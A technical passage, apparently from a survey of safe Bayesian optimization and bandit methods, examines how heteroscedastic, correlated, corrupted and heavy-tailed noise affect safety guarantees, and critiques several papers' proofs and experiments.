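The method also allows exploration with every strategy that the data have not yet shown to violate a constraint, which SafeOpt must not do. With the more limited feedback, it begins by taking every action, including the unsafe ones, about √T times.

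The constants are also large. For ten actions, one constraint, δ = 0.05 and no corruption, the bound on total violation exceeds the number of rounds until about round 164,000. Each round can add at most 1 to the total, so the bound is uninformative before then.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) likewise limits the rate of violations rather than ruling out each one.

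Some safety limits apply to a total, such as a patient's cumulative dose of a drug. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies limits of this kind. Each action uses up part of a fixed budget, and an adversary may falsify the recorded use. The algorithm checks the recorded budget before each round and, once the check fails, switches permanently to an action that uses nothing. Recorded use therefore stays within the budget in every run, and true use can exceed the budget by at most the total amount of falsification in the records of use.

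This guarantee holds even if the amount of corruption is unknown, because the stopping rule doesn't depend on it. If the algorithm has a valid upper bound Γ on the corruption, its regret is of order √T + Γ under favourable conditions on the data, or T^(2/3) + Γ·T^(1/3) with forced exploration. When no such bound is available, Wang and colleagues compare several candidate values for Γ on the same data, which adds regret.

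## Noise whose size depends on the action

Most of the bounds so far assume the same noise scale for every reading. In practice, the noise often grows as actions become more aggressive. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, mention robots whose next position is harder to predict at higher speed, and drugs whose effects vary with the dose. The readings may then be noisiest near the safety limit, where the algorithm has the least room for error.

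Noise is heteroscedastic if its distribution depends on the action. The usual model keeps the sub-Gaussian condition but replaces the constant R with a function ρ(x), the noise scale at action x. In the dial example, suppose the machine vibrates more as it works harder, so the gauge's noise scale is 0.05 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.8, where the true margin is only 0.2.

### One scale for every action

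The operator wants intervals of half-width 0.2 from plain averages at both positions, each with a failure probability of at most 0.001. The table shows how many readings this takes under different assumptions about the scale, and the actual failure probability of the interval at position 0.8 if the noise is normal.

| Assumed scale | Readings at 0 | Readings at 0.8 | Misses at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
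| True scales, 0.05 and 0.5 | 1 | 96 | 0.01% |
| Worst case, 0.5 at both | 96 | 96 | 0.01% |
| Average, 0.275 at both | 29 | 29 | 3.1% |
| Scale at the start, 0.05 at both | 1 | 1 | 69% |

The worst-case scale is valid but requires 95 unnecessary readings at x = 0. The average scale gives a miss rate 31 times the promised rate at x = 0.8. The mistake in the last row is likely in safe exploration, because an operator who estimates one scale from past readings has taken most of them well inside the safe region, where the gauge has little noise.

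### Weighted kernel regression

Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, give noisier readings less weight. Let Σ_t be the diagonal table with entries ρ(x_1)², ..., ρ(x_t)². In the notation used above, their estimate is

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λΣ_t)⁻¹ y_{1:t}

The formula for the posterior deviation σ_t(x) also has λΣ_t in place of λI, and the multiplier is

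β = B + (1/√λ)·√(ln det(I + Σ_t⁻¹K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The proof is to divide each reading and its function k(·, x_i) by ρ(x_i), so that all the noise has scale 1, and then apply the bound from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. The interval therefore holds for all actions and rounds at once, even when the algorithm chooses actions based on past readings. SafeOpt can use this interval directly if ρ is known.

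Suppose the operator has eight readings at 0 and eight at 0.8, with B = 2, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1. At x = 0, the weighted half-width is 0.11, compared with 0.95 if the operator uses the scale 0.5 for every reading. At x = 0.8, the weighted half-width is slightly larger, 1.06 compared with 0.96. This is because the quiet readings carry more information, which raises the determinant and therefore the multiplier, but they add little information about the slope.

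Unequal noise also affects which action is worth measuring. Kirschner and Krause describe a problem where every action comes in a quiet and a noisy version with the same value. Choosing the action with the highest upper bound does not favor the quiet version. They score a reading at x by the information it carries, ln(1 + σ_t(x)²/(λρ(x)²)), and weigh this against the regret it may add. In a test with 30 actions, a linear function and noise scales between 0.1 and 1, one of their algorithms had lower regret than the usual upper-bound rule, whether or not that rule used weighted regression.

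SafeOpt measures wherever its interval is widest, so it also ignores how noisy each measurement would be. If the gauge also has little noise at 0.4, an operator who knows that the margin is a straight line can estimate it at 0.8 as twice the reading at 0.4 minus the reading at 0. The noise in this estimate has scale 0.11, compared with 0.35 for the average of two readings at 0.8. SafeOpt could instead choose the expander or maximizer whose measurement would give the most information. The safety proof would still hold, because it allows SafeOpt to measure any certified action, but the proof that it explores the whole reachable set would need to be redone.

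### Correlated readings

The weighted interval requires each noise term to have mean zero given the past. Correlated noise violates this, because earlier errors help to predict the next one. Teutsch and colleagues cover both unequal and correlated sub-Gaussian noise with a matrix C, for which the mean of exp(sᵀε) must be at most exp(sᵀCs/2) for every list of numbers s. The noise part of their half-width becomes

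√(2 ln(4π_t Z/δ))·√(w(x)ᵀ C w(x)) + a grid term.

When the readings are independent, C is diagonal and the second square root is √(Σ w_i(x)²ρ(x_i)²). A user who doesn't know the correlations exactly can replace C with any matrix that bounds it from above.

Suppose that every pair of readings at x = 0.8 has correlation 0.25. The average of eight readings then has a noise scale of 0.29, instead of 0.18 for uncorrelated readings, and no number of readings brings it below 0.25, even though the noise in each reading has mean zero. Like their other bounds, this one would work for SafeOpt only in stages.

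### Learning the noise scale

The function ρ is rarely known. Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, learn it while they search for an action with a high mean and a low variance. Their algorithm, RAHBO, takes k readings at each chosen action and computes their average and their sample variance. It then does the following:

1. It treats the sample variance as a noisy reading of ρ(x)² and fits a second kernel regression to these values, which gives upper and lower bounds on ρ² at every action.
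2. It puts the upper bounds for the measured actions into Σ_t, divided by k, and caps them at a known maximum.
3. It fits the weighted regression for f to the averages.
4. It picks the action with the highest value of the upper bound on f minus α times the lower bound on ρ², where α sets how much the user dislikes variance.

The method needs three assumptions beyond the usual ones on f. The function ρ² must have a known norm bound in the space of its own kernel. The variance of the noise must equal the squared sub-Gaussian scale, as it does for Gaussian noise. The error of the sample variance must also be sub-Gaussian with a known scale.

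Normal noise, the standard example, violates the last assumption because its sample variance has a chi-squared distribution, which is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Underestimating the noise is the dangerous error, and the tail on that side does satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition. But kernel regression can give a reading a negative weight, so the proof needs both tails to satisfy it. The sub-exponential bound of Teutsch and colleagues could fill this gap for measurements planned in advance.

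Using the known maximum also brings back some of the waste the method is meant to avoid. For the scale of the error in a sample variance of k readings, Makarova and colleagues suggest √(2/(k − 1)) times the largest possible variance, which they call rather conservative. With k = 10 and a maximum noise scale of 0.5, this is 0.118, while the variance at x = 0 is 0.0025. An operator who averages the sample variances needs about 3,750 rounds of ten readings to show that the noise scale at x = 0 is below 0.1, at a failure probability of 0.001. If the noise is known to be normal, the operator can use a chi-squared interval instead and usually needs only about 20 readings in total.

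*Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reduces the effect of an overly cautious noise limit for linear functions with d features and a single unknown noise scale. The width of its confidence sets grows like √(dσ² + σ_0²), where σ is the true scale and σ_0 the assumed upper limit, so σ_0 is no longer multiplied by √d. With σ = 0.05, σ_0 = 0.5 and d = 100, this expression equals 0.71, compared with 5 for √d·σ_0. With the dial's two features, the reduction is small, from 0.71 to 0.51.

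Makarova and colleagues tested RAHBO on four problems against ordinary GP-UCB with weighted regression:

- On a sine function with two equally high peaks, one in a quiet region and one in a noisy region, GP-UCB concentrated on the noisy peak and RAHBO on the quiet one.
- On the Branin function, a standard test problem with three equally good optima, GP-UCB measured the noisiest optimum most often.
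- On a simulation of the Swiss X-ray free-electron laser, built from real measurements, RAHBO found settings with much lower variance and only slightly lower mean pulse energy.
- When they tuned a fraud detector on 285,000 card transactions, both methods had similar mean error, but RAHBO's results varied less between validation sets.

These tests support RAHBO as a way to find reliable settings. They don't show that its intervals are valid, because Makarova and colleagues used a constant multiplier of 2 and fitted the kernel parameters to data. None of the test problems had a safety constraint.

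Using a fixed number of repeats, k, wastes evaluations on unpromising actions. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) instead sets the number of repeats according to the estimated uncertainty.

### Actions not yet tried

Safe exploration has to judge actions where nobody has measured the noise. When the safety limit applies to f, the operator can do this without knowing how noisy the gauge will be at those actions. The interval at an untried action depends on the noise in the readings already taken, since Σ_t contains ρ only at measured actions. The operator can therefore certify x = 0.8 from quiet readings elsewhere.

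The operator can't plan the number of readings at 0.8 in advance. The regression has to use the worst-case noise scale for the first readings there, until repeats justify a smaller one. In *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025), the algorithm learns a valid scale for each reading only after choosing the action. It also sets a minimum scale, which keeps a nearly noise-free reading from getting almost unlimited weight.

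### When the outcome itself is random

The safety margin itself may vary from one use to the next, whereas the analysis so far treats noise as measurement error. If the margin does vary, f(x) is only its average, and an action with a safe average can still do harm. At x = 0.8, the average margin is 0.2. If the margin is normally distributed with the noise scale of 0.5 as its standard deviation, it falls below zero in 34 percent of uses.

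More data can't fix this. Taking 96 readings at 0.8 would mean about 33 failures.

The constraint should then limit the probability of a bad outcome. For sub-Gaussian variation, the margin falls below h with probability at most p if

f(x) − ρ(x)·√(2 ln(1/p)) ≥ h.

With p = 0.001, the square root is 3.7. If the scale rises linearly from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.8, only positions up to 0.26 meet this condition, whereas the limit on the average allows positions up to 1. Because p applies to each use, the operator needs p = 0.0005 to keep the chance of any failure in 100 uses below 5 percent, which raises the square root to 3.9.

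Heavy tails are a much harder problem when the noise is in the outcome itself than when it comes from a gauge. A median of means can still recover f(x) despite extreme readings, but those readings now reflect real failures. If the operator knows only the variance, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality raises the multiplier on the noise scale from 3.7 to 31.6. The condition then fails even at x = 0, where the average is 1 and the scale is 0.05.

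The noise at untried actions now also matters, because ρ(x) appears in the constraint. The operator needs an upper bound on ρ(x) before trying x. RAHBO's second regression supplies one if its assumptions hold, and a limit on how fast ρ can grow would also give one. Suppose the operator knows that ρ(0) is 0.05 and that ρ rises by at most 1 per unit of dial. With a lower bound of 0.8 on f(0) and the slope limit of 2, the first step reaches x = 0.11 instead of 0.4. Either assumption is risky for a machine that runs smoothly up to some setting and then starts to oscillate, because the noise can jump just where the operator needs the bound.

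Readings usually mix variation in the outcome with measurement error from the gauge, and their spread alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Treating all of it as variation in the outcome is cautious. A calibration test on a fixed, known quantity can show how much of the variance comes from the gauge.

A limit on the probability of failure does not limit how bad the failures are. Two standard measures of the tail show the difference. When higher outcomes are safer, the value-at-risk at level p is the p-quantile of the outcome, and the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share p of outcomes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that a CVaR of at least zero implies that the outcome is zero or below with probability at most p, so CVaR is the stricter requirement. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR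 with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026) points out that value-at-risk does not depend on the shape of the tail beyond the quantile.

The earlier machine, which has a margin of 1 in 95 percent of runs and −15 in the rest, passes both tests because its average margin is positive and its value-at-risk at the 10 percent level is 1. Its CVaR at that level is −7. If the rare failures had a margin of −0.1 instead, the value-at-risk would still be 1, but the CVaR would be 0.45.

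### Safe optimization with limits on the outcome

Several safe algorithms allow for heteroscedastic noise but still constrain the average. König, Ozols and colleagues (*Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, 2023) add a safety constraint to RAHBO and tune a precision positioning system used in the semiconductor industry. They learn the noise variance only for the objective. Their constraint applies to an average measured with constant noise, and they suggest modelling its noise variance as a possible extension. Tokmak and colleagues also constrain the function itself, and they include an experiment with Student-t noise whose scale depends on the action. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constrains the function itself too.

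Dragazis and Pacchiano do limit the outcome. In their model a doctor chooses a dose a between 0 and 1 for each patient, and the harm is

g(a)·(c + ξ),

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0, c depends linearly on the patient's features, and ξ is sub-Gaussian noise with a known scale κ. Both the average harm and its spread grow with the dose. The harm stays below a limit τ with probability at least 1 − p if

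g(a)·(c + κ√(2 ln(1/p))) ≤ τ.

With c = 1, κ = 0.5 and τ = 1, a limit on the average allows the full dose, but symmetric noise would break the limit half the time at that dose. With p = 0.01, the condition allows g(a) only up to 0.40.

Their algorithm divides each observed harm by g(a), so that the noise has the same scale at every dose, and then runs ordinary linear regression. It replaces c with the highest value in its confidence set and picks the best dose that still meets the condition. Its regret is of order d√T for d features. It needs no seed set, because a dose of zero is harmless. In this model, g and κ together determine the spread of the noise at every dose, including untried ones. That is a strong assumption for a real drug, and Dragazis and Pacchiano list more general forms of heteroscedastic noise as future work.

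In simulations of 10,000 rounds each, their algorithm broke the limit in 0.02 percent of rounds, or about two per run. An algorithm that limits only the average harm broke it in 13 to 24 percent of rounds, depending on τ. This shows how much the choice of constraint matters, but the second algorithm was not designed to limit individual outcomes. They also used battery data from NASA, with current as the dose and temperature as the harm. In that test, they fitted a linear model to about half of the data, treated it as the truth, and reported only regret.

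Another approach limits how often bad outcomes occur over a run, without using a noise model. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a trial in which a new treatment may fall short of standard care by more than a set tolerance for at most, say, 1 percent of patients. After each patient, the algorithm compares the observed outcome with an upper estimate of what standard care would have achieved. It widens its intervals after violations and narrows them when there are few.

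The limit covers only the share of violations, not their size, so it can't rule out a disaster for one patient. With an update rate of 1 and no initial adjustment, it also requires a trial of more than 200 patients, because the formula for the allowed violation rate per step otherwise gives zero or a negative number. The constraint based on estimated standard care requires an even lower rate, to allow for errors in that estimate.

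Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a strategy for a sequence of actions, has many methods that limit the CVaR of an episode's total cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents one, and *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) lists others. One of them estimates the cost distribution with a normal model or quantile regression and enforces the limit through a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that grows while the strategy exceeds the limit. This steers the final strategy towards safety, but the algorithm has to run unsafe episodes before the penalty grows.

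## Where the noise limit comes from, and what can be promised without one

Every interval so far needs a number that describes the noise: the scale R, a moment bound v, a hard limit E or a corruption budget C. Weighted regression needs the noise scale separately for each action. LoSBO does not need the norm bound B, which Fiedler and colleagues consider the weakest point of SafeOpt's guarantee, but it still needs E. Without further assumptions, no method can reliably estimate such a number from the measurements, because it depends on errors so rare that they may not have occurred yet.

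### Why the readings can't supply the number

Suppose the operator takes 100 readings at x = 0 on the usual machine, where the margin is 1 − x. A second machine has margin −2x, which is zero at x = 0 and negative at every other position. Its gauge gives the same readings at x = 0 as the first machine's, except that on average one reading in 10,000 is −9,999. The mean reading is then 0.9999 − 0.9999 = 0, the true margin, so the noise has mean zero, and its variance is finite. But in 99 percent of runs none of the 100 readings is −9,999, and the operator can't tell the two machines apart from the readings.

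Making the extreme reading rarer and larger makes the two machines arbitrarily hard to tell apart. An operator who needs a guarantee that covers all noise of finite variance must therefore stay at the seed. The same is true when the corruption budget is unknown, but here no adversary is needed.

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) state a version for finite variance. It says that for any rule that always gives a finite interval, the chance that the interval contains the mean can be arbitrarily small for some distributions. On the dial, the norm bound still gives a valid finite interval because it limits f(0) to between −2 and 2, but the readings can't narrow that interval.

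Estimating the noise from the spread of the readings, a common practice, can fail when large errors are rare. Suppose a gauge shows 1 with probability 0.9995 and −2,000 otherwise, so that the true margin is −0.0005. In 95 percent of runs of 100 readings, every reading is 1. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the usual interval (the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard error) has zero width and misses the true margin. By the central limit theorem, this interval becomes accurate with enough readings for any distribution of finite variance, but no single number of readings is enough for all of them.

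The estimate itself is not the problem, since a median of means doesn't require the standard deviation τ. Only its half-width does.

Hammouda and colleagues measure how bad the situation is with a share s between 0 and 1. Divide the noise by its standard deviation and call the result ξ. Then s is the largest number for which noise terms with ξ² ≤ s·n/ln(1/δ) contribute at least a share s of the variance. A user who knows a lower limit on s can get a valid interval without knowing τ, and its length is of order

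τ·√(ln(1/δ)/(s·n)),

so s·n acts as an effective sample size.

For the machine that reads 1 in 95 percent of runs and −15 in the rest, the readings of 1 contribute only 5 percent of the variance. With 20 readings and δ = 0.05, s is 0.05, so they count as about one reading. From 57 readings on, s is 1, because the operator can then expect to see some failures.

But s can't be learned either. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every distribution with share at least s must have the length given above, even when the data come from a distribution with a larger share. Using s therefore replaces one unknown number with another, though s may be easier to defend because it doesn't change with the units or scale of the noise.

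### Symmetry as a substitute

Some assumptions about noise, such as symmetry, don't involve a number. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* constructs exact confidence bounds for a mean from independent, symmetrically distributed readings, without requiring a bound on their moments.

A crude version shows why this is possible. If the noise is symmetric, each reading is above f(x) with probability at most one half. The lowest of ten readings is therefore above f(x) with probability at most 1/1,024, however heavy the tails. For the dial's normal gauge with scale 0.1, the lowest of ten readings at x = 0 averages about 0.85. This is a higher lower bound than the 0.8 in the original expansion steps, but it covers only one position and one fixed number of readings.

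But symmetry is as hard to check as a moment bound, for the same reason. On the machine that reads −15 in 5 percent of runs, the true margin is 0.2, but in 60 percent of cases the lowest of ten readings is 1. A bound that should fail once in a thousand times therefore fails more than half the time.

### Bandits that don't know their noise

Bandit researchers have worked out how much regret increases when the learner doesn't know what the noise is like. Their results are more encouraging than those for safety, and comparing the two shows what is special about a safety constraint.

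Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, call an algorithm consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in a class. They prove that when R is unknown, no algorithm that is consistent for all sub-Gaussian rewards can have regret of order ln T. The same holds for bounded rewards whose range is unknown, so the result doesn't depend on heavy tails. It holds because for any reward distribution, there is another that is almost impossible to tell apart from it but has a much higher mean.

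Their remedy is to multiply the squared half-width by a function g(t) that grows slowly without bound, which makes the regret only slightly worse than logarithmic. Eventually g(t) is large enough for the true noise, and the intervals are valid from then on. When this happens depends on the unknown noise scale. For a known R they suggest starting g at 8R². If that is the level g(t) has to reach, with g(t) = ln t the intervals become valid at about round 3,000 for R = 1 and about round 80 trillion for R = 2. Until then a bandit algorithm only loses some reward, but SafeOpt would be certifying actions as safe with invalid intervals, and it does most of its expanding early.

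For heavy-tailed rewards, *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues, 2023) showed that an algorithm that doesn't know v or α can't match the regret achievable when both are known, without some other assumption. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) then worked out how much not knowing them increases the regret. The table gives the power of T in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms.

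| α | v and α known | α known, v unknown | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finite variance) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The last column gives the regret of a single algorithm, which tries each action a scheduled number of times, compares medians of means, and commits to the best action. Its regret is sublinear for every fixed α above 0, though no algorithm can achieve this uniformly as α approaches 0. The median of means uses neither parameter, but the best schedule depends on α. The algorithm uses the schedule for α = 1, so its regret matches the middle column only in the first row. It never needs a half-width, so it never needs the number that, by Bahadur and Savage's result, can't be obtained. As with an unknown corruption budget, v can appear in the regret bound even though the algorithm isn't given its value, whereas a safety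 test needs that value.

Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, ask which extra assumption is just strong enough to restore the known-parameter rates. Their answer is a condition on what rare rewards can hide. Leave out any set of rewards with total probability p, and let V be the variance of the remaining rewards times 1 − p. The condition limits the amount that the omitted rewards add to the mean to

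a·√(p·V), for every such set with p up to q.

After about 1/p readings, the omitted rewards have typically not appeared, and √(p·V) is roughly the standard error of the average. So the condition limits the omitted rewards' contribution to the mean to a fixed number of standard errors, and an interval computed from the observed spread can cover it. Every symmetric distribution with a finite mean satisfies the condition, with a = √1.5 and q = 1/4.

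This concerns rare high rewards, which make a good action look poor. A safe algorithm would instead need a limit on how good a bad action can look when its low readings are rare. The machine with 5 percent failures violates that limit for every a when q is at least 0.05, because its remaining readings are all equal and V is zero.

The constants a and q also have to be known. Do and Nguyen prove that no algorithm has logarithmic regret on every problem that satisfies the condition for some unknown a and q. Their algorithm is also slow to start. With q = 1/4 and a planned 10,000 rounds, it takes 2,073 readings of each action before it computes its first bound.

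### Sampling the noise

The noise limit therefore has to come from outside the run. A manufacturer may guarantee it, or the operator can attach the gauge to a test piece whose margin is known and record the errors. For the reasons above, the operator can't estimate a moment of the noise reliably from these errors, but can estimate quantiles. For example, the samples are enough to bound the level that only 10 percent of errors exceed, without any assumption about the tail.

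Tokmak and colleagues build a version of SafeOpt on this fact. Instead of requiring R or v, they assume the user can draw independent samples from the noise distribution, using a formula, a simulator or some other source. Apart from the multiplier, their algorithm differs from SafeOpt only in using the norm bound in place of a separate slope limit.

The noise limit can come from the scenario approach, a method for optimization under uncertainty. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) describes its general form. The method replaces an uncertain constraint with one constraint for each of m random samples (the scenarios), solves the resulting problem, and bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint for a new sample. Here the problem is to find the smallest limit that no sampled error exceeds, so the solution is the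 largest sampled error.

The probability bound is easy to derive in this case. Let ν be the acceptable chance that a real error exceeds the limit. The largest of m samples is too low only if all m of them fall below the (1 − ν)-quantile of the error size, which happens with probability (1 − ν)^m. In round t, the algorithm makes this at most

κ_t = 6κ/(π²t²).

These values add up to κ over all rounds. Tokmak and colleagues use ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which requires 71 scenarios in round 1 and 171 in round 200 for a single function. If the algorithm measures a reward and a separate constraint, round 1 requires 94 scenarios. The number of scenarios grows only logarithmically with t and 1/κ, but roughly in proportion to 1/ν.

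Let ē_t be the largest sampled error in round t. The new multiplier is

β_t = B + √(Λ_t/λ)·√(ē_1² + ... + ē_t²),

where Λ_t is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ and is always below 1. This comes from the first step of the standard proof, in which the noise enters through the single quantity N_t. The usual second step bounds N_t with a martingale. Tokmak and colleagues bound it by the Euclidean length of the noise vector, and bound that length by replacing each noise term with its scenario limit.

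The theorem states that all actions during the run are safe and that the algorithm ends with an action within a chosen accuracy of the best reachable one. Each conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − ν over the real noise and confidence 1 − κ over the sampled scenarios.

For noise known only to be R-sub-Gaussian, they recommend sampling from a normal distribution with standard deviation R as a cautious substitute. This isn't always cautious. For example, noise that is 3R or −3R with a total probability of 2 percent, and zero otherwise, is R-sub-Gaussian, but it reaches a magnitude of 3R about seven times as often as the normal samples do.

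### One round or the whole run

The proof of the theorem has a gap. Under the scenario bound, the noise in any given round exceeds its limit with probability at most ν. But the interval in round t depends on the noise in all t rounds, and the proof assumes that all t limits hold at once. Dividing κ among the rounds doesn't help, because κ covers only the chance of an unlucky sample. With ν = 0.1, a union bound on the chance that some limit fails reaches 1 after ten rounds, so it gives no guarantee from then on.

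The typical case is better than ν suggests, but still not good enough. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the expected violation probability is at most 1/(m + 1) for a one-variable problem like this one. This bound is 1/72 in round 1 and 1/172 in round 200. Summed over 200 rounds, it gives about 1.3 expected exceedances, and the chance of at least one is nearly three quarters.

An interval can still be valid when an error exceeds its limit. With normal noise, most errors are far below their limits, so the vector of limits is usually much longer than the noise vector, and the intervals are probably valid far more often than the proof can show. With heavy tails, a single error can be larger than all the others combined, so this margin is much less reliable.

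The repair is simple if a computer can draw the scenarios from a formula. Dividing ν among 200 rounds gives 0.0005 per round, which requires about 14,800 scenarios in round 1 and 36,000 in round 200. If an operator has to record the errors on a test stand, even the published version needs about 30,500 of them over 200 rounds, because every round uses fresh scenarios. The repair also raises the noise limits. They increase by less than half for normal noise, but become about 35 times as large for the power law in which errors above u have probability u^(−1.5).

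### A floor that doesn't go away

Because the multiplier uses the length of the noise vector, it loses the benefit of averaging. Unless the noise is zero, the scenario limits don't shrink, so the sum of their squares grows at least in proportion to t, and the multiplier grows at least like √t. The posterior deviation at a repeatedly measured action falls like 1/√t, so its product with the multiplier doesn't shrink toward zero.

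After n readings at x = 0 on the dial, the noise part of the half-width is almost exactly the root mean square of ē_1, ..., ē_n. With normal noise of scale 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the half-width is about 0.35 after eight readings and 0.31 after 200. It never falls to 0.2, which the standard interval reaches after eight readings. Measuring elsewhere doesn't avoid this limit. If k(x, x) = 1, the posterior deviation at any action is at least √(λ/(t + λ)) after t readings, so the half-width stays near or above the same root mean square.

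The result resembles the floor for bounded, arbitrary noise, with the scenario limits in place of E. Such a floor is reasonable if the errors may share a bias. Here the samples are assumed to be independent, which would allow averaging, but the multiplier doesn't use that assumption.

When noise has heavy tails, the interval's width depends on whether the sampler happens to draw a rare large error. Suppose the sampler reproduces a gauge that is off by 5 units once in a thousand readings. The first eight rounds use 768 scenarios, and there is a 54 percent chance that at least one contains such an error. If one does, the half-width after eight readings is above 1.8, and the operator can't move. Otherwise it is about 0.35, and exploration begins. In later rounds about one scenario limit in seven is 5, so new intervals have a half-width of about 1.9.

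The floor also affects whether the algorithm ever stops. The theorem promises termination by any round t that satisfies

t ≥ 8·β_t²·γ_t·(N + 1)/(ln(1 + λ⁻²)·Δ²),

where N is the number of reachable actions, Δ is the required accuracy and γ_t is the maximum information gain. Tokmak and colleagues remark that this requires β_t to grow no faster than √t, and they acknowledge that they don't prove it does. Even if they did, it wouldn't be enough. If β_t² grows like t, the right-hand side grows like t·γ_t, which outpaces the left. A sufficient condition would be that β_t²·γ_t grows more slowly than t, and a multiplier that grows at least like √t can't meet it.

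For unbounded noise, β_t eventually grows faster than √t as well, because the number of scenarios keeps increasing and the largest one grows without limit. For normal noise, this happens too slowly to see in a plot of 200 rounds. The algorithm can still stop in practice if the noise is small compared with the required accuracy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What the experiments compared

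Tokmak and colleagues ran two synthetic tests and one robot simulation, all with ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. The first test used a random function of norm 1, uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, and a required accuracy of 0.1. The noise was too small for the floor to have a visible effect, and their algorithm found the maximizer safely and did about as well as SafeOpt with standard intervals.

The second test is the relevant one for heavy tails, because the noise at action a was |a|/5 times a Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom. Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm explored cautiously and stayed safe, while the standard version took unsafe actions. But they gave the standard version a noise scale of R = 0.00001, and the true standard deviation at a = 1 is about 0.22, some 22,000 times as large. Normal noise of that size would very probably have led the standard version to take unsafe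 actions too, so its failure is little evidence that the heavy tail was to blame. A fairer test would give the standard version a scale that matches the largest standard deviation and check whether the heavier tail still causes violations. They also don't report how often violations occurred over repeated runs.

The third experiment tuned two parameters of a controller for a simulated Franka Emika robot arm. The reward favoured reaching the target quickly with small inputs, and the constraint required the distance to the target to fall sufficiently. In 200 rounds the algorithm found a better controller without violating the constraint, even though the best rewards lay close to the safety limit. The noise was normal with the same variance everywhere, so the simulation doesn't test heavy tails. It does illustrate the stopping problem, because the required accuracy was 0.001 and the full width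 of each interval stays above 0.05 if the stated 10⁻⁴ is the variance.

An operator who can write down the noise distribution has better options than the scenario approach. For example, the variance of Student's t noise has a known formula, and a median-of-means estimate can use that variance to give an interval that keeps shrinking as measurements are added. The scenario approach is most useful when the noise comes from a simulator or a recording and has no formula.

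### Limiting the violation rate instead

Another option is a weaker guarantee. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone allow a chosen fraction of unsafe actions, for example 10 percent of a run, and in return assume nothing about f beyond a known safe seed. They need no norm bound or slope limit, and the kernel may be wrong.

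Their algorithm adjusts SafeOpt's multiplier with a running score that rises after each unsafe action and falls after each safe one. A score of zero or less sets the multiplier to zero, 0.95 sets it to 1.96, and 1 or more makes it infinite, which sends the algorithm back to the seed.

For a run of 50 rounds with a target rate of 30 percent and an update rate of 2, a violation adds 1.45 to the score and a safe round subtracts 0.55. If the score starts at zero and the first action is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45 and the algorithm returns to the seed for a round. The score then falls to 0.90, which gives a multiplier of 1.6, then to 0.35, which gives 0.45, and then below zero. Because the target rate permits some violations, the algorithm then drops its safety margin and accepts any action whose estimate clears the threshold.

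An unsafe action can occur only when the score is below 1, and each one raises the score by a fixed amount, so the number of unsafe actions is limited. If the safety feedback is exact, this guarantee doesn't depend on probability.

With noisy feedback, the algorithm cannot be sure which actions were unsafe, so it again needs a number describing the noise. Zhang and colleagues assume independent noise and a known upper bound on the probability that it exceeds any given level. The algorithm counts every reading below ω as a violation, with ω set high enough that, with probability 1 − δ, it counts every unsafe action. For 25 rounds, δ = 0.1 and normally distributed noise in the dial's gauge, ω is 0.26. If the operator knows only the variance of the noise, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives ω = 1.54.

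Noise samples can replace the known tail bound here too. The method estimates the whole tail from the samples, and for 25 rounds it would need more than 130,000 of them at 99 percent confidence. Using the largest sample as ω, as in the scenario approach, would require only about 1,100.

Their proof for the noisy case assumes that returning to the seed always produces a safe count. This is true only for exact feedback, because a noisy reading at the seed can also fall below ω. The conclusion still holds with a small change to the proof. Just before the last truly unsafe action of the run, the score was below 1, which limits the number of counted violations up to that point. No unsafe action comes later, so false alarms reduce exploration but not safety.

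The algorithm can stop exploring altogether. With ω = 1.54, an ordinary reading of 1 at the dial's seed counts as a violation. Once the algorithm has returned to the seed, the score keeps rising and the algorithm never leaves. Avery and colleagues, who build on this method, avoid the problem by counting any action from a known safe fallback as safe, whatever the reading.

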